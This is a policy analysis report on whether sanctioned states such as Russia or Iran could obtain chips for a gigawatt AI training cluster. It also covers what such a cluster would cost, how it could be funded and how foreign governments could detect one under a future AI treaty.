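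Huawei's equipment has advantages over smuggled Nvidia servers for a sanctioned host. Huawei could install and repair it and supply spare parts. A CloudMatrix rack draws about 35 kilowatts on average, a third as much as Nvidia's current racks, so an inexperienced builder would find it easier to cool. But 490,000 chips would fill more than 20,000 racks.

### How much of Huawei's output a site would take

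A gigawatt site could not use all of the 1.5 million chips equally well. Half of them are 950PRs, which Huawei designed for the first stage of answering a user's request, when the model reads the prompt. That work needs a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory bandwidth. Training a large model on 950PRs would be slow. That leaves 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs, which would need the following amount of power:

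(430,000 × 1,458 W + 320,000 × 1,000 W) × 1.4 = about 1,330 MW

So one gigawatt would take 75% of them. The share may be even higher. Huawei planned to make at most 1.6 million dies, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Each chip uses two dies, so the plan would yield at most 800,000 chips of all kinds.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits production more than processors do. HBM consists of stacks of memory dies placed beside the processor. Chinese companies stockpiled over 10 million foreign stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Chinese memory makers can supply enough for only about 240,000 of this year's chips. SMIC also takes around eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips,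 according to JP Morgan estimates cited by Tom's Hardware.

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could make about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028 using only Chinese HBM. A site with 360,000 would take more than a third of that. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million in 2030, and the same site would take only 2–3% of them. Russia could not have a gigawatt of power ready before about 2029–2031, so chip supply may improve in time, but the site would by then be far behind the world's largest.

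Until then, Chinese customers want more chips than Huawei can make. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba are all rushing to order the 950. Beijing is adding to the demand for Huawei's chips by keeping out the Nvidia H200s stranded in Hong Kong, because it does not want to become more dependent on American suppliers. There are about 600,000 of these H200s, according to CNews' *Парадоксы мировой чиповой войны. Сотни тысяч дефицитных GPU Nvidia зависли в Гонконге* (2026), with about two-thirds of the computing capacity of Huawei's output this year. The government would find it awkward to send Huawei's chips to Russia after denying its own companies Nvidia's.

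### Sberbank's hopes

Sberbank develops GigaChat, Russia's best-known AI model. In May 2026, during President Putin's visit to China, Sberbank's chief executive, German Gref, said on state television that the bank was "hoping" to use Chinese chips for GigaChat. Bryanski's Reuters report notes that Gref did not say which chips. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* names the Ascend 950 as the most likely candidate and predicts a long wait behind Chinese buyers. A later report carried by Euronext said that Gref had discussed a purchase during the visit. Neither report mentions a signed order, a quantity or a delivery date.

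Gref was still complaining of a shortage in September. He told Sberbank's annual technology conference that Russian models were about six months behind Chinese ones and that he feared the gap would last, according to the radio station Говорит Москва. He said the companies that win are those that can run many experiments at once, which takes a lot of computing capacity. Коммерсантъ reported that he believes Chinese developers do not face the same limits. He would have had less reason to say this if a large shipment of Ascends had arrived over the summer.

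Sberbank has still kept developing its models. In November it presented GigaChat 4, which can carry out complex multi-step tasks, according to CNews. Alexander Vedyakhin, Gref's deputy, has argued that models have reached a "saturation point" in size and that the next step is to compress them. Smaller models do suit many business tasks, but this view is also convenient for Sberbank because it cannot get enough chips.

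Russian companies can also avoid much of the cost of training by starting from Chinese models that are free to download, which weakens the commercial case for a gigawatt site in Russia. T-Bank, a large private bank, built its models on Alibaba's Qwen and says this saves up to 90% of the cost of starting from scratch, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Yandex and Sber already own clusters big enough to train large models of modest size from scratch, although the same analysis claims that no Russian company can train large models this way.

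Interest in Chinese hardware is spreading to smaller companies. CNews' *Группа Rubytech протестировала российские LLM на китайских GPU* (2026) reports that the Russian equipment maker Rubytech finished testing Russian language models on Chinese GPUs in its own "Artificial Intelligence Machine" in August 2026. The test was meant to check whether the machine suits companies building their own AI systems. Running a finished model for one company takes only a few servers, so success would be little evidence about training on hundreds of thousands of chips. In November, CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* described Russian firms as suffering from real "microchip hunger" and announced a meeting on Chinese alternatives for 3 December.

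The state may become a customer too. According to CNews, the working group that proposed in October to allow foreign GPUs in state systems also warned that foreign hardware may not work well with Russian software. The digital ministry replied that all the relevant agencies would have to agree and that the systems must stay secure. If the government adopts the proposal, Chinese chipmakers would gain a protected market, but their supply of chips would not increase.

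### Why Russia cannot make its own

Before 2022 two Russian companies, MCST and Baikal Electronics, designed ordinary processors for servers and personal computers. TSMC made them in Taiwan. It stopped deliveries after Russia invaded Ukraine, and more than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal chips were stranded there, according to The Russia Program. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Shadayev, admitted that no factory in the country could produce such processors.

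Russia's most advanced commercial chip factory, run by Mikron near Moscow, uses a process of about 90 nanometres, which leading manufacturers reached in the early 2000s. Huawei's accelerators are made on a 7-nanometre process. China spent many years and enormous sums reaching that level, and it used foreign machines that Russia cannot buy. Russia is very unlikely to make its own accelerators in useful numbers before the late 2030s.

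The government also looked into moving production of the Russian processors to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong. Both were unwilling because they feared American secondary sanctions, even though these processors were far less sensitive than accelerators.

Huawei might be bolder, since the United States has restricted its purchases of American technology since 2019. But it still sells phones and telecoms equipment around the world and needs banks to handle the payments. It reportedly closed its division selling servers and storage to Russian companies at the end of 2022. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world broke American export controls. The department later softened this to a warning about the risks, though the guidance did not change, according to Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*. A Russian bank already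 under sanctions could ignore the warning more easily than a Chinese bank handling its payment.

### Chinese chips for Iran

The public record contains no confirmed sale of Ascend chips to Iran and no Iranian plan as specific as Gref's remark. Iran also has no factory that could make an accelerator.

Chinese technology companies have good reason to be careful with Iran. The telecoms company ZTE admitted illegally shipping American equipment there and agreed in 2017 to pay a penalty of over $1 billion. A year later the United States temporarily banned it from buying American parts, which almost shut it down. Canada arrested Huawei's finance director, Meng Wanzhou, in December 2018 at the request of American prosecutors, who accused her of misleading a bank about Huawei's business in Iran. She spent almost three years under house arrest.

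A 250 MW cluster, about the largest that Iran could keep supplied with power during the war, would hold around 120,000 Huawei 910C chips, with the capacity of 98,000 H100s. That is more than a quarter of the 910Cs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year. The American naval blockade would not necessarily keep the chips out, because a railway connects China with Iran through Kazakhstan and Turkmenistan. But the shipment would fill roughly 5,000 racks, which would be hard to hide on that line, and Israel and the United States would have good reason to look for them.

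### Chinese tenants in Siberia

In the reverse arrangement, a Chinese company would bring its own chips to Siberia and buy Russian electricity. It would keep ownership of the equipment, so no chips would be sold. Aris reported in May 2026 that China had already signed up as a customer, but the details in his article support only a much weaker claim.

| Reported activity | Evidence | What it amounts to |
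|---|---|---|
| Chinese carmakers in Russia buy more cloud services | Spending up thirteenfold, "according to reports" | Real purchases, for ordinary data |
| Alibaba and Tencent use Russian data centres | "Reported to be exploring" them | No named contract |
| MWS, the cloud company of the telecoms group MTS, works with Chinese partners | MWS's own proposal | An offer by the seller |
| Sberbank buys Chinese chips | Gref's hopes and discussions | No announced order |

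The carmakers' spending is the only actual trade in the table, and it has little to do with AI training. Russian law requires companies to keep Russian users' personal data in the country, so Haval, Chery and Geely need local servers for the cars they sell there. The thirteenfold increase in their spending could also have started from a very small sum.

Aris makes an economic case as well. He puts the electricity bill for a 10 MW server farm at about $475,000 a month in Siberia and over $1.1 million in Shanghai. Scaled up to a gigawatt, the saving would be roughly $750 million a year:

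($1.1 million − $0.475 million) × 100 × 12 = $750 million

But few companies would build a training cluster in Shanghai, and most of the saving disappears when Siberia is compared with the places where a Chinese company would build. Since 2022 China has encouraged companies to put large data centres in its western provinces and Inner Mongolia, where electricity costs about what Aris gives for Siberia. Inner Mongolia also has cold winters, and a company building there does not have to send scarce chips across a border into a country at war.

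Chinese AI companies rent data centres abroad, in countries such as Malaysia, mainly to use Nvidia chips that they cannot buy at home, and Russia cannot buy those chips either. They also have little reason to move to Siberia for electricity, because China is adding hundreds of gigawatts of generating capacity a year.

### Beijing's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft list of 40 technologies whose export they want to control, 23 of them in AI (商务部, 2026). Public comments closed on 15 November. China's existing list prohibits the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a larger number, according to CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025). The draft would add 14 technologies to the prohibited list and 26 to the restricted list.

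The rules for clusters apply to systems with at least 10,000 accelerators, about 2% of what a gigawatt site would need. According to the journalist 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a company would need a licence to sell a complete centre of that size abroad or to hand over the source code of its management software. The draft also restricts any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks in the world's top ten.

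The ministry's spokesperson described several exceptions in answers published by Xinhua, the state news agency. The table shows how the draft would apply to the arrangements relevant to this report.

| Arrangement | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A Russian or Iranian buyer imports finished chips | Not covered |
| A Chinese company sells a complete centre with 10,000 or more accelerators | Licence needed |
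| A Chinese company builds and runs its own centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| A Chinese company installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence needed |
| A foreign customer uses a Chinese model over the internet | Not covered |
| A foreign customer downloads an openly published model | Not covered |

A Chinese tenant in Siberia would face less paperwork than a Russian buyer of a complete cluster. The Russian buyer could import the chips separately, but would then have to build a working cluster without some of the technology it most needs. China's export controls cover methods for connecting the chips, scheduling their communication and keeping a training run going when some of them fail. They also cover chip design, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), so Russia could not easily buy a Chinese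 design for its own future factories.

The ministry says the list is not aimed at any particular country. Its purpose is to keep Chinese technology from leaking out or being misused. Although it was not written to enforce a treaty, it would make enforcement easier, because exporters of the listed technologies have had to register the recipient, the country, the intended use and the expected price since 16 October. The main gap is finished chips, which Beijing could cover with a separate order.

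### China inside or outside a treaty

If China joined an AI treaty, it could fairly easily prevent Russia or Iran from getting enough Chinese chips for a gigawatt site. One company makes most of the suitable chips, a handful of factories supply it, and the Chinese government has strong influence over all of them. The government would also have good reason to intervene, because a foreign cluster built with Chinese chips would put China in breach of its promises and give the United States an excuse to leave the treaty.

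If China stayed out, its companies could train at home, where a gigawatt cluster would use less than 0.1% of the country's electricity. China might still sell chips to Russia as a political favour, but it would have to take them from its own developers during a race with the United States. Those developers would lose less towards 2030, when Huawei may have many more chips.

The argument that China either can block the route or does not need it may not hold if China signs a treaty but intends to cheat, because it might then want a foreign host. Inspectors could visit data centres in Inner Mongolia, but they would have no right to enter one in Krasnoyarsk, and Beijing could deny any connection with it. The plan would be risky because a treaty with serious verification would probably count the chips leaving Huawei's factories, and nearly half a million missing ones would be hard to explain.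 China would also have to trust Russia with its most valuable models.

Chinese companies might also act against Beijing's wishes. In 2025 Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it for $2–2.5 billion. Beijing opened an investigation within two weeks and in April 2026 ordered the companies to cancel the deal, 荣 reports. By August Manus was independent again. The founders were willing to take their technology abroad without asking permission, but the government could still reverse the move months later, even though the company was in Singapore and the buyer was American.

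Small quantities of hardware are harder to control. Chinese traders have sold Russia machine tools and electronics throughout the war in Ukraine, while Beijing has denied arming either side. Resellers could divert Ascend servers in the same way, especially if officials did not look closely. If 2% of Huawei's 2026 output reached Russia, the country would receive 30,000 chips with the combined capacity of about 18,000 H100s. That would add substantially to what Russia has now, but it would be only about 5% of the capacity of a gigawatt site filled with Huawei's chips. To obtain the rest, a reseller would have to place orders so large that Huawei, and therefore Beijing, would know about them.

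## What a gigawatt site costs, and what Russia and Iran have built

At American prices in late 2026, a gigawatt training cluster costs about $35–40 billion to build, excluding a power station. The Russian state could fund one if it made the project a high enough priority. No Russian company could pay for it alone, and Iran would struggle to pay for a quarter of it. Neither country is known to have built a computing site as large as 200 MW.

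### The bill at American prices

Bernstein, an investment research firm, estimated in October 2026 that a gigawatt data centre costs between $34.6 billion and $39.5 billion, depending on the accelerators. A data centre with Nvidia's Rubin systems is at the top of that range.

| Part of a Rubin site | Cost |
|---|---|
| 3,557 racks at $7.52 million each | $26.8 billion |
| Land and buildings | $4.5 billion |
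| Electrical equipment | $3.2 billion |
| Cooling | $1.8 billion |
| Other mechanical and electrical systems | $3.2 billion |
| Total | $39.5 billion |

At 72 accelerators per rack, the site would hold about 256,000, with the computing capacity of roughly 2.25 million H100s. Nvidia's figures imply 400,000 accelerators per gigawatt, but Bernstein's lower number fits Epoch AI's projection for the Stargate site in Shackelford County.

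These estimates go out of date quickly. In June Bernstein put the cost of a Rubin site at $47.3 billion. Its estimate has fallen since, mostly because it now forecasts lower memory prices and less storage in each rack. A year earlier the firm's figure was $35 billion, while Nvidia was quoting $50–60 billion, according to Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Bernstein suspected that Nvidia already had later, more expensive generations in mind.

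Some of the disagreement is about what a gigawatt means. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives $44 billion per gigawatt, but that is a gigawatt of server power, without the cooling. For a site that draws one gigawatt in total, at an overhead ratio of 1.4, the cost is lower:

$44 billion ÷ 1.4 = about $31 billion

### What sanctions do to the bill

A sanctioned host would pay a similar total for much less computing. Its site would hold 490,000 Nvidia H100s or the same number of Huawei 910Cs. The H100s would cost about $16 billion at the 2024 price of the Indian servers, $32,500 per chip. The Huawei systems would cost about $10 billion, based on 2025 press reports that a 384-chip CloudMatrix sold for about $8 million.

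The table rests on three further assumptions. Switches, cables and storage for the H100s cost $3 billion. The building and its equipment cost the same as Bernstein's figure for an American site. A captive power plant of 1,280 MW costs an illustrative $2,000 per kilowatt, or $2.6 billion, while the American site uses the grid.

| Site | Computing equipment | Building and cooling | Power plant | Total | Cost per H100-equivalent |
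|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin, United States | $26.8 billion | $12.7 billion | none | $39.5 billion | $18,000 |
| Smuggled H100s, 2024 price | $19 billion | $12.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $34 billion | $70,000 |
| Smuggled H100s, 50% mark-up | $27 billion | $12.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $42 billion | $86,000 |
| Huawei 910C, Chinese price | $10 billion | $12.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $25 billion | $65,000 |
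| Huawei 910C, 50% mark-up | $15 billion | $12.7 billion | $2.6 billion | $31 billion | $78,000 |

Nobody has tested the price of half a million smuggled accelerators, so the 50% mark-up is only a guess. The real mark-up could be higher, since an order that large would push up grey-market prices. Even without a mark-up, the sanctioned host pays almost four times as much as an American company for the same computing capacity. A site built with Huawei's chips looks cheaper than one built with H100s, but much of that saving disappears if the chips perform as poorly in practice as DeepSeek's researchers found.

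### Who in Russia could pay

The site would cost about $34 billion, or 2.8 trillion roubles at the November exchange rate, if it were built with smuggled H100s at their 2024 price. The table compares that with what the likely payers spend.

| Payer | Spending per year | Time to spend $34 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex, all investment | about $1.8 billion | 19 years |
| Sberbank, AI plan for 2024–2026 | $2.4 billion | 14 years |
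| All Russian buyers of AI hardware | $1.5–2.5 billion | 14–23 years |
| Russian federal budget | about $555 billion | three weeks |

Яндекс (2026) reports that it invested 115 billion roubles in the first nine months of the year, which the table scales up to twelve months. That money pays for equipment across the company, including its delivery and taxi businesses. Yandex had 318 billion roubles ($3.8 billion) in cash and short-term deposits at the end of September and almost no net debt, so it could borrow. Even if lenders let it borrow twice its yearly operating earnings, it would raise only about $8 billion, less than a quarter of the cost of a gigawatt site. The company does not plan to raise its capital spending this year, and it withdrew its financial forecasts after the October drone attacks on its data centres.

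Sberbank is bigger, but its intentions are less clear. Its old strategy set aside 600 billion roubles for AI over three years, Коммерсантъ reports, while the 2027–2029 strategy, presented on 12 November, gives no amount. German Gref said the bank would invest in its own data centres and might buy companies in that market. He also promised shareholders a return on capital of at least 21% and said the bank would keep subsidizing loss-making businesses only if it considers them strategic. A training cluster is very unlikely to earn 21%, so the bank would have to consider it strategic and subsidize it.

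bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) gives the budget for all Russian buyers of AI hardware and compares it with Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which together expected to invest $635–665 billion in 2026. At market exchange rates, the four companies are investing more than the entire Russian federal government spends.

So a gigawatt site would have to be a state project. In the first ten months of 2026, the federal budget ran a deficit of 5.2 trillion roubles, or 2.3% of GDP, on spending of 38.4 trillion (Коммерсантъ, *Дефицит бюджета России за январь — октябрь составил 5,2 трлн рублей*, 2026) and revenue of 33.2 trillion (Кашеварова, *Дефицит федерального бюджета РФ за январь-октябрь 2026 года составил ₽5,2 трлн*, 2026). Paying for the site in a single year would increase that deficit by more than half. Spreading the cost over three years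 would take about 950 billion roubles a year, roughly 2% of federal spending. A government at war could afford that for something it considered vital, but it would have to borrow the money or take it from something else. The Finance Ministry has limited extra bond issues this year to 1 trillion roubles, to leave credit for other borrowers, and one year of spending on the site would use up almost all of that.

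Russia exports roughly $400 billion of goods a year, so spending $19 billion on computing equipment over three years would take less than 2% of its export income. Finding banks willing to process the payments would be harder than finding the foreign currency.

### What Russian interest rates add

Few investors would lend for such a project while Russian interest rates are this high. On 23 October the Bank of Russia kept its key rate at 14% and raised its forecast for future rates, partly because it now expects the temporary loss of production capacity to push up prices for longer. It expects the key rate to average 12.5–13.5% in 2027, according to trend.at's *Russische Zentralbank hält Leitzins bei 14,0 %* (2026).

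The standard way to turn a building cost into equal yearly payments uses the interest rate *r* and the equipment's life in years, *n*:

yearly payment = cost × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

In Epoch AI's model of an American site, the owner pays 24% of the price of the servers and 13% of the price of the buildings each year. Those shares correspond to lives of about 5 and 11 years at an interest rate of about 6.5%. At 14% they rise to 29% and 18%:

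American rate: $19 billion × 0.24 + $15.3 billion × 0.13 = about $6.5 billion a year

Russian rate: $19 billion × 0.29 + $15.3 billion × 0.18 = about $8.3 billion a year

The $1.8 billion difference is at least three times the cluster's whole electricity bill in Siberia, so expensive credit more than cancels out the savings from cheap power. This figure overstates the real burden because part of the Russian rate only offsets inflation, but a company would also pay several points more than the key rate. The state could lend to the project at a lower rate, but taxpayers would then bear the difference.

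### What Iran could pay

Iran's cheapest way to build a full gigawatt site would be with Huawei chips and Mapna turbines, at about $24 billion. That is more than half of the roughly $40–45 billion Iran earned from oil exports in 2024, a fairly good year. This year's oil income is almost certainly much lower because of the American blockade.

The state budget is no better as a source of money. After the collapse of the rial, Iran's general budget is probably worth only a few tens of billions of dollars at the market rate, and it has to cover salaries, pensions, the war and repairs. The government could not pay its private power producers the $1.5 billion it owed them in 2024. A 250 MW cluster, about the largest Iran could power during the war, would cost roughly $6 billion, four times what the Energy Ministry spent on power plants in eighteen months. The Revolutionary Guards have income outside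 the budget, including from oil, and might pay for a cluster of a few tens of megawatts.

### How much Russia has built

Russia's Energy Ministry counts about 5 gigawatts of data centres connected to the grid, almost three times the 1.8 gigawatts of commercial, state and corporate data centres that the property consultancy NF Group counts. ServerNews, which reports both, also gives an earlier figure of 4 gigawatts for 2025 that explicitly includes cryptocurrency mining. That total had grown by a third in a year, and another year of similar growth would bring it to about 5 gigawatts, so the ministry's figure seems to include mining too.

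Electricity use supports this reading. The ministry expects data centres to use 2.4% of Russia's electricity in 2026. If the country uses roughly 1,170 TWh, that is 28 TWh, or an average of 3.2 gigawatts. Sites with a combined capacity of 1.8 gigawatts could not use that much even at full load all year. Mining farms, whose machines cannot train AI models, probably account for about 3 of the 5 gigawatts.

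The remaining 1.8 gigawatts, spread over the whole country, are not much more than one American campus has. SpaceXAI's campus near Memphis was already operating at 1.3 gigawatts in July, according to bne IntelliNews.

Russia's largest single computing site is probably the bitcoin farm that BitRiver built at Bratsk, with a capacity of about 100 MW. Among ordinary data centres, Yandex's site in Kaluga, designed for 63 MW, is one of the largest. A gigawatt cluster would have about ten times the capacity of the Bratsk site and sixteen times that of the Kaluga site. The Stolypin Institute, a Russian economic think tank, suggests building several data centres of up to 200 MW each in Siberia and joining them into one network, which is the most ambitious idea for the region that ServerNews mentions.

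### Forecasts for 2030

The Energy Ministry forecasts 15.3 gigawatts of data centres within five years. Another forecast, of unclear origin, is for only 2 to 2.5 gigawatts more by 2030. The two probably start from different totals. Adding the smaller forecast to NF Group's count gives about 4 gigawatts of ordinary data centres, while the ministry's total includes miners and may also include power that developers have requested but will never use.

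Planned spending suggests the lower forecast is more likely. In mid-2026 Russia had 128 data centre projects in planning, worth 1 trillion roubles (about $12 billion), according to TechCentral.ie's *Russia shuts down 38 data centres due to energy crisis* (2026). At Bernstein's figure of $12.7 billion per gigawatt for everything except the computers, that would build slightly less than one gigawatt, or about 1.9 gigawatts if Russian builders work at half the American price. The ministry's forecast would require more than 10 gigawatts of new sites in five years, and Russia's turbine makers could not equip enough new power stations for them either.

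### Suspended projects and the industry survey

Russian companies had suspended 38 data centre projects, worth 168.6 billion roubles (about $2 billion), in the three years to June 2026. TechCentral.ie ran a headline saying that Russia had shut down the centres, but its article is about unfinished projects. Only 42 projects, worth 282 billion roubles, were under active construction. Their number had fallen by more than 41% since May 2023 and their total value by more than 26%, so the average project had grown. It was worth 6.7 billion roubles, and the gigawatt site would cost more than 400 times as much.

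Companies stopped building because credit was expensive and electricity was scarce. Stanislav Mirin, an analyst quoted in the article, says a data centre typically takes ten years to recover its costs, which makes many projects unviable at Russian interest rates. Firms that rent out computing power suffer most because they depend on loans. In the Moscow region, which has three-quarters of the country's commercial capacity, approval for a new power connection often takes more than a year.

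A survey published in November 2026 points the same way. The engineering company HIGH ENERGY questioned 1,200 people who work for data centre operators, their customers, cloud companies and equipment suppliers. Antipov gives the results:

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had met power shortages | about 64% |
| Postponed a launch | 33.8% |
| Built a smaller site than planned | 16.2% |
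| Suspended construction | 8.2% |
| Abandoned a project | 2.8% |
| Expect the shortage to get worse by 2030 | 48.8% |

HIGH ENERGY recommends gas piston engines as an alternative to the grid, so it has a commercial interest in the shortage. The percentages are shares of respondents, not of data centres, and an operator, its customer and its supplier may all have been describing the same delayed building. The typical delay was only six months to a year. Half of the respondents would still choose Moscow or its region for a data centre, and only 14% were considering a move elsewhere. The survey is therefore mainly evidence about Moscow and is little help in judging a site beside a Siberian dam or a gas field.

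### The charge for unused grid capacity

The Energy Ministry has been preparing its proposed charge for reserved grid capacity since at least March 2026. It wanted to stop grid companies from building lines that nobody uses and to make large customers plan their growth more carefully, according to Interfax's *Russian Energy Ministry discusses payment by data centers for maximum grid capacity* (2026). Deputy prime minister Alexander Novak took the idea to the prime minister, who approved work on it. An industry council warns that the charge could raise rents for server space by 20–25%, Antipov reports. The government has not settled the terms.

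The minimum charge would mainly be a problem before all of a cluster's accelerators are installed. A sanctioned host would receive them in batches over several years. If it reserved the whole gigawatt at the start, the 70% minimum could leave it paying for 700 MW while using 100 MW. It would do better to build its own power plant or to reserve capacity in steps, though other customers might then take the capacity it hadn't reserved.

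### Iran's AI programme and data centres

Iran has large ambitions for AI but very little equipment. In 2024 the Supreme Council of the Cultural Revolution, which sets science and education policy, approved a national AI strategy meant to put the country among the world's top ten within about a decade. The government founded a National AI Organization the same year, but officials and members of parliament disagreed over its status. In March 2025 the government presented a prototype of a national AI platform, developed with researchers at Sharif University in Tehran and designed to keep working when Iran is cut off from the global internet. The final version was due around March 2026, just after the bombing began.

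Iran's reported state funding for AI is about $100 million. At the price of the Indian servers, that would buy about 3,000 H100s, or 0.6% of a gigawatt cluster, if Iran could find a seller and spent nothing on buildings or staff.

Iran's largest known computing site was the Rafsanjan bitcoin farm, which drew 175 MW in 2021. Telecoms companies, banks and cloud firms run many ordinary data centres because the state wants Iranian websites hosted in Iran. None is known to be nearly as large as Rafsanjan, and most probably draw a few megawatts at most. Rafsanjan shows that Iranians can connect a large electrical load and equip the site with imported machines, but those machines were not accelerators.

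### Whether the political system is the real obstacle

Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, argues that Russia's shortages of money and chips are symptoms of a system in which a small circle holds all the power. Technology stagnates under such a system, he writes, because innovators threaten the people at the top and have no courts to protect them. He cites the MIT historian Loren Graham, who told a Russian audience in 2016 that the country invented things well but failed to commercialize them because it wanted "the milk without the cow", where the cow stood for property rights, political competition and independent courts.

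His evidence for Russia is that talent and capital leave. Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, also founded Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands and sells AI computing power to Microsoft under a contract worth billions. VK, a social media company that stayed in Russia and has state support, has lost more than 80% of its share value in five years. In Iran, sanctions helped local versions of Amazon and Uber grow in the 2010s, until members of the elite seized the businesses and many founders gave up. Russia's AI law of July 2026 may add to the problem. Natalya Kasperskaya, head of the software company InfoWatch, said it would cement the monopoly of Sberbank and Yandex, bne IntelliNews reports.

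China is a counterexample. A single party runs the country, yet its AI industry is the only one that competes with America's, and Kiselev names DeepSeek alongside ChatGPT as a company changing the world economy. Chinese firms compete fiercely with each other and have a huge home market, so his argument may be more about competition and secure ownership than about concentrated power itself.

States under sanctions have also completed expensive strategic projects. North Korea built nuclear weapons with one of the poorest economies in Asia. Iran installed thousands of centrifuges to enrich uranium, first with smuggled parts and designs and later with its own. Russia's Arctic LNG 2, a gas export plant with a budget of about $21 billion, is the closest of these in cost to a gigawatt site. The United States sanctioned it in late 2023, after much of the money had been spent. Its owner, Novatek,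 replaced American turbines with Chinese ones and started production. The plant had no buyer for about a year, until China began taking its cargoes in August 2025.

These projects needed no venture capital or independent courts, and neither would a training cluster built for the state, so Kiselev's argument is a weak reason to think Russia could not put up the building. But Iran and North Korea could learn to make the essential parts at home, and a centrifuge or a warhead stays useful for decades. Neither Russia nor Iran can make accelerators, and a cluster falls far behind within about five years unless its hardware is replaced, so the host would have to buy most of it again.

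Kiselev is more persuasive about the people and companies that would use the machines. Engineers who can keep hundreds of thousands of accelerators working together are rare, and Russia has lost many of its specialists to companies such as Nebius. The government would find it much harder to bring them back than to have a cluster built.

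## How such a site would be found, and whether it could be attacked

Foreign governments would very probably find a gigawatt training cluster in Russia or Iran during construction, at least a year before it could train a leading model. Whether anyone could then attack it depends on the country and the reason for the attack. Ukraine put several Russian data centres out of action in October 2026, and the United States and Israel bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026, but all of those strikes were part of wars and none enforced an agreement on AI.

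### What gives the site away

Construction is the hardest part to hide. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most of the world's land about every five days, and anyone can download the pictures. Epoch AI sometimes starts its search for a data centre with only the name of a county. Its analysts found an Amazon site in Mississippi by looking for freshly cleared land and comparing the new buildings with an Amazon data centre they already knew.

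A cover story would not do much to hide such a site, because analysts can check it against satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of sites in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates with the companies' announcements and finds that the two do not always match.

The table lists the main signs, with rough timings for a site that takes three years to build.

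| Sign | Time before the first large training run | What else it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Orders for turbines and transformers | 3–4 years | An ordinary power project |
| Cleared land and foundations | 2–3 years | A factory or warehouse |
| Large accelerator purchases | 2–3 years, in batches | Cloud companies buying stock |
| High-voltage lines and a substation | 1–2 years | A smelter or steelworks |
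| Hundreds of outdoor cooling units | About 1 year | Very little else |
| Waste heat | A few months | A smelter or power station |

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) also lists customs records, which show where key components go. Reporters used such records to trace the 1,111 Indian servers. Six large Russian turbines would also be hard to hide, because two ministries argue publicly about how many the factories deliver.

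Staff can give a site away too. In September 2026 employees of a Yandex data centre showed off its equipment and said they worked in the town of Sasovo, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company’s supercomputers* (2026). Drones hit the building the next month. Yandex had never kept the location secret, but a gigawatt site would need several thousand builders, most of them carrying phones that could reveal where it was.

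### How likely and how fast detection is

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A gigawatt site is a hundred times that threshold. Cooling is the main clue, because a 10 MW cluster fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs the kind of cooling plant that normally serves a much larger building. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

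The 10 MW figure comes from one test of a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. The program found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it, which is limited evidence for a general rule. The figure also applies only if nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think that actively concealed clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice, although this would be difficult at the upper end. A gigawatt site would hold 490,000 H100s.

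Counting chips gives a weaker limit. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for after further work. That is twice what a gigawatt site needs, so the count alone cannot rule out such a site. But those chips probably belong to many owners, and the largest documented delivery to Russia was under 9,000 chips.

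In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) judged that a state would find it easier to hide a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in a mine or an ordinary industrial building than under the sea. Lorries can deliver servers to a factory without attracting attention. Larger sites would be harder to disguise, because a gigawatt data centre posing as a factory would need the power supply of a large smelter but would have no product.

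Once the site is running, there is little time left to respond. Four published treaty proposals would ban training runs above a limit of between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and large runs typically achieve a little over a third of that:

490,000 × 990 trillion × 0.35 = 1.7 × 10²⁰ operations per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.7 × 10²⁰) = about 5,900 seconds, or 1.6 hours

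10²⁷ ÷ (1.7 × 10²⁰) = about 5.9 million seconds, or 68 days

So treaty members would have to find the site and act during construction. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom, suggests that they could at least find it. Iran began building Fordow in secret around 2007. The American, British and French leaders revealed the plant in September 2009, more than two years before it started enriching uranium, even though it was far smaller than a gigawatt data centre.

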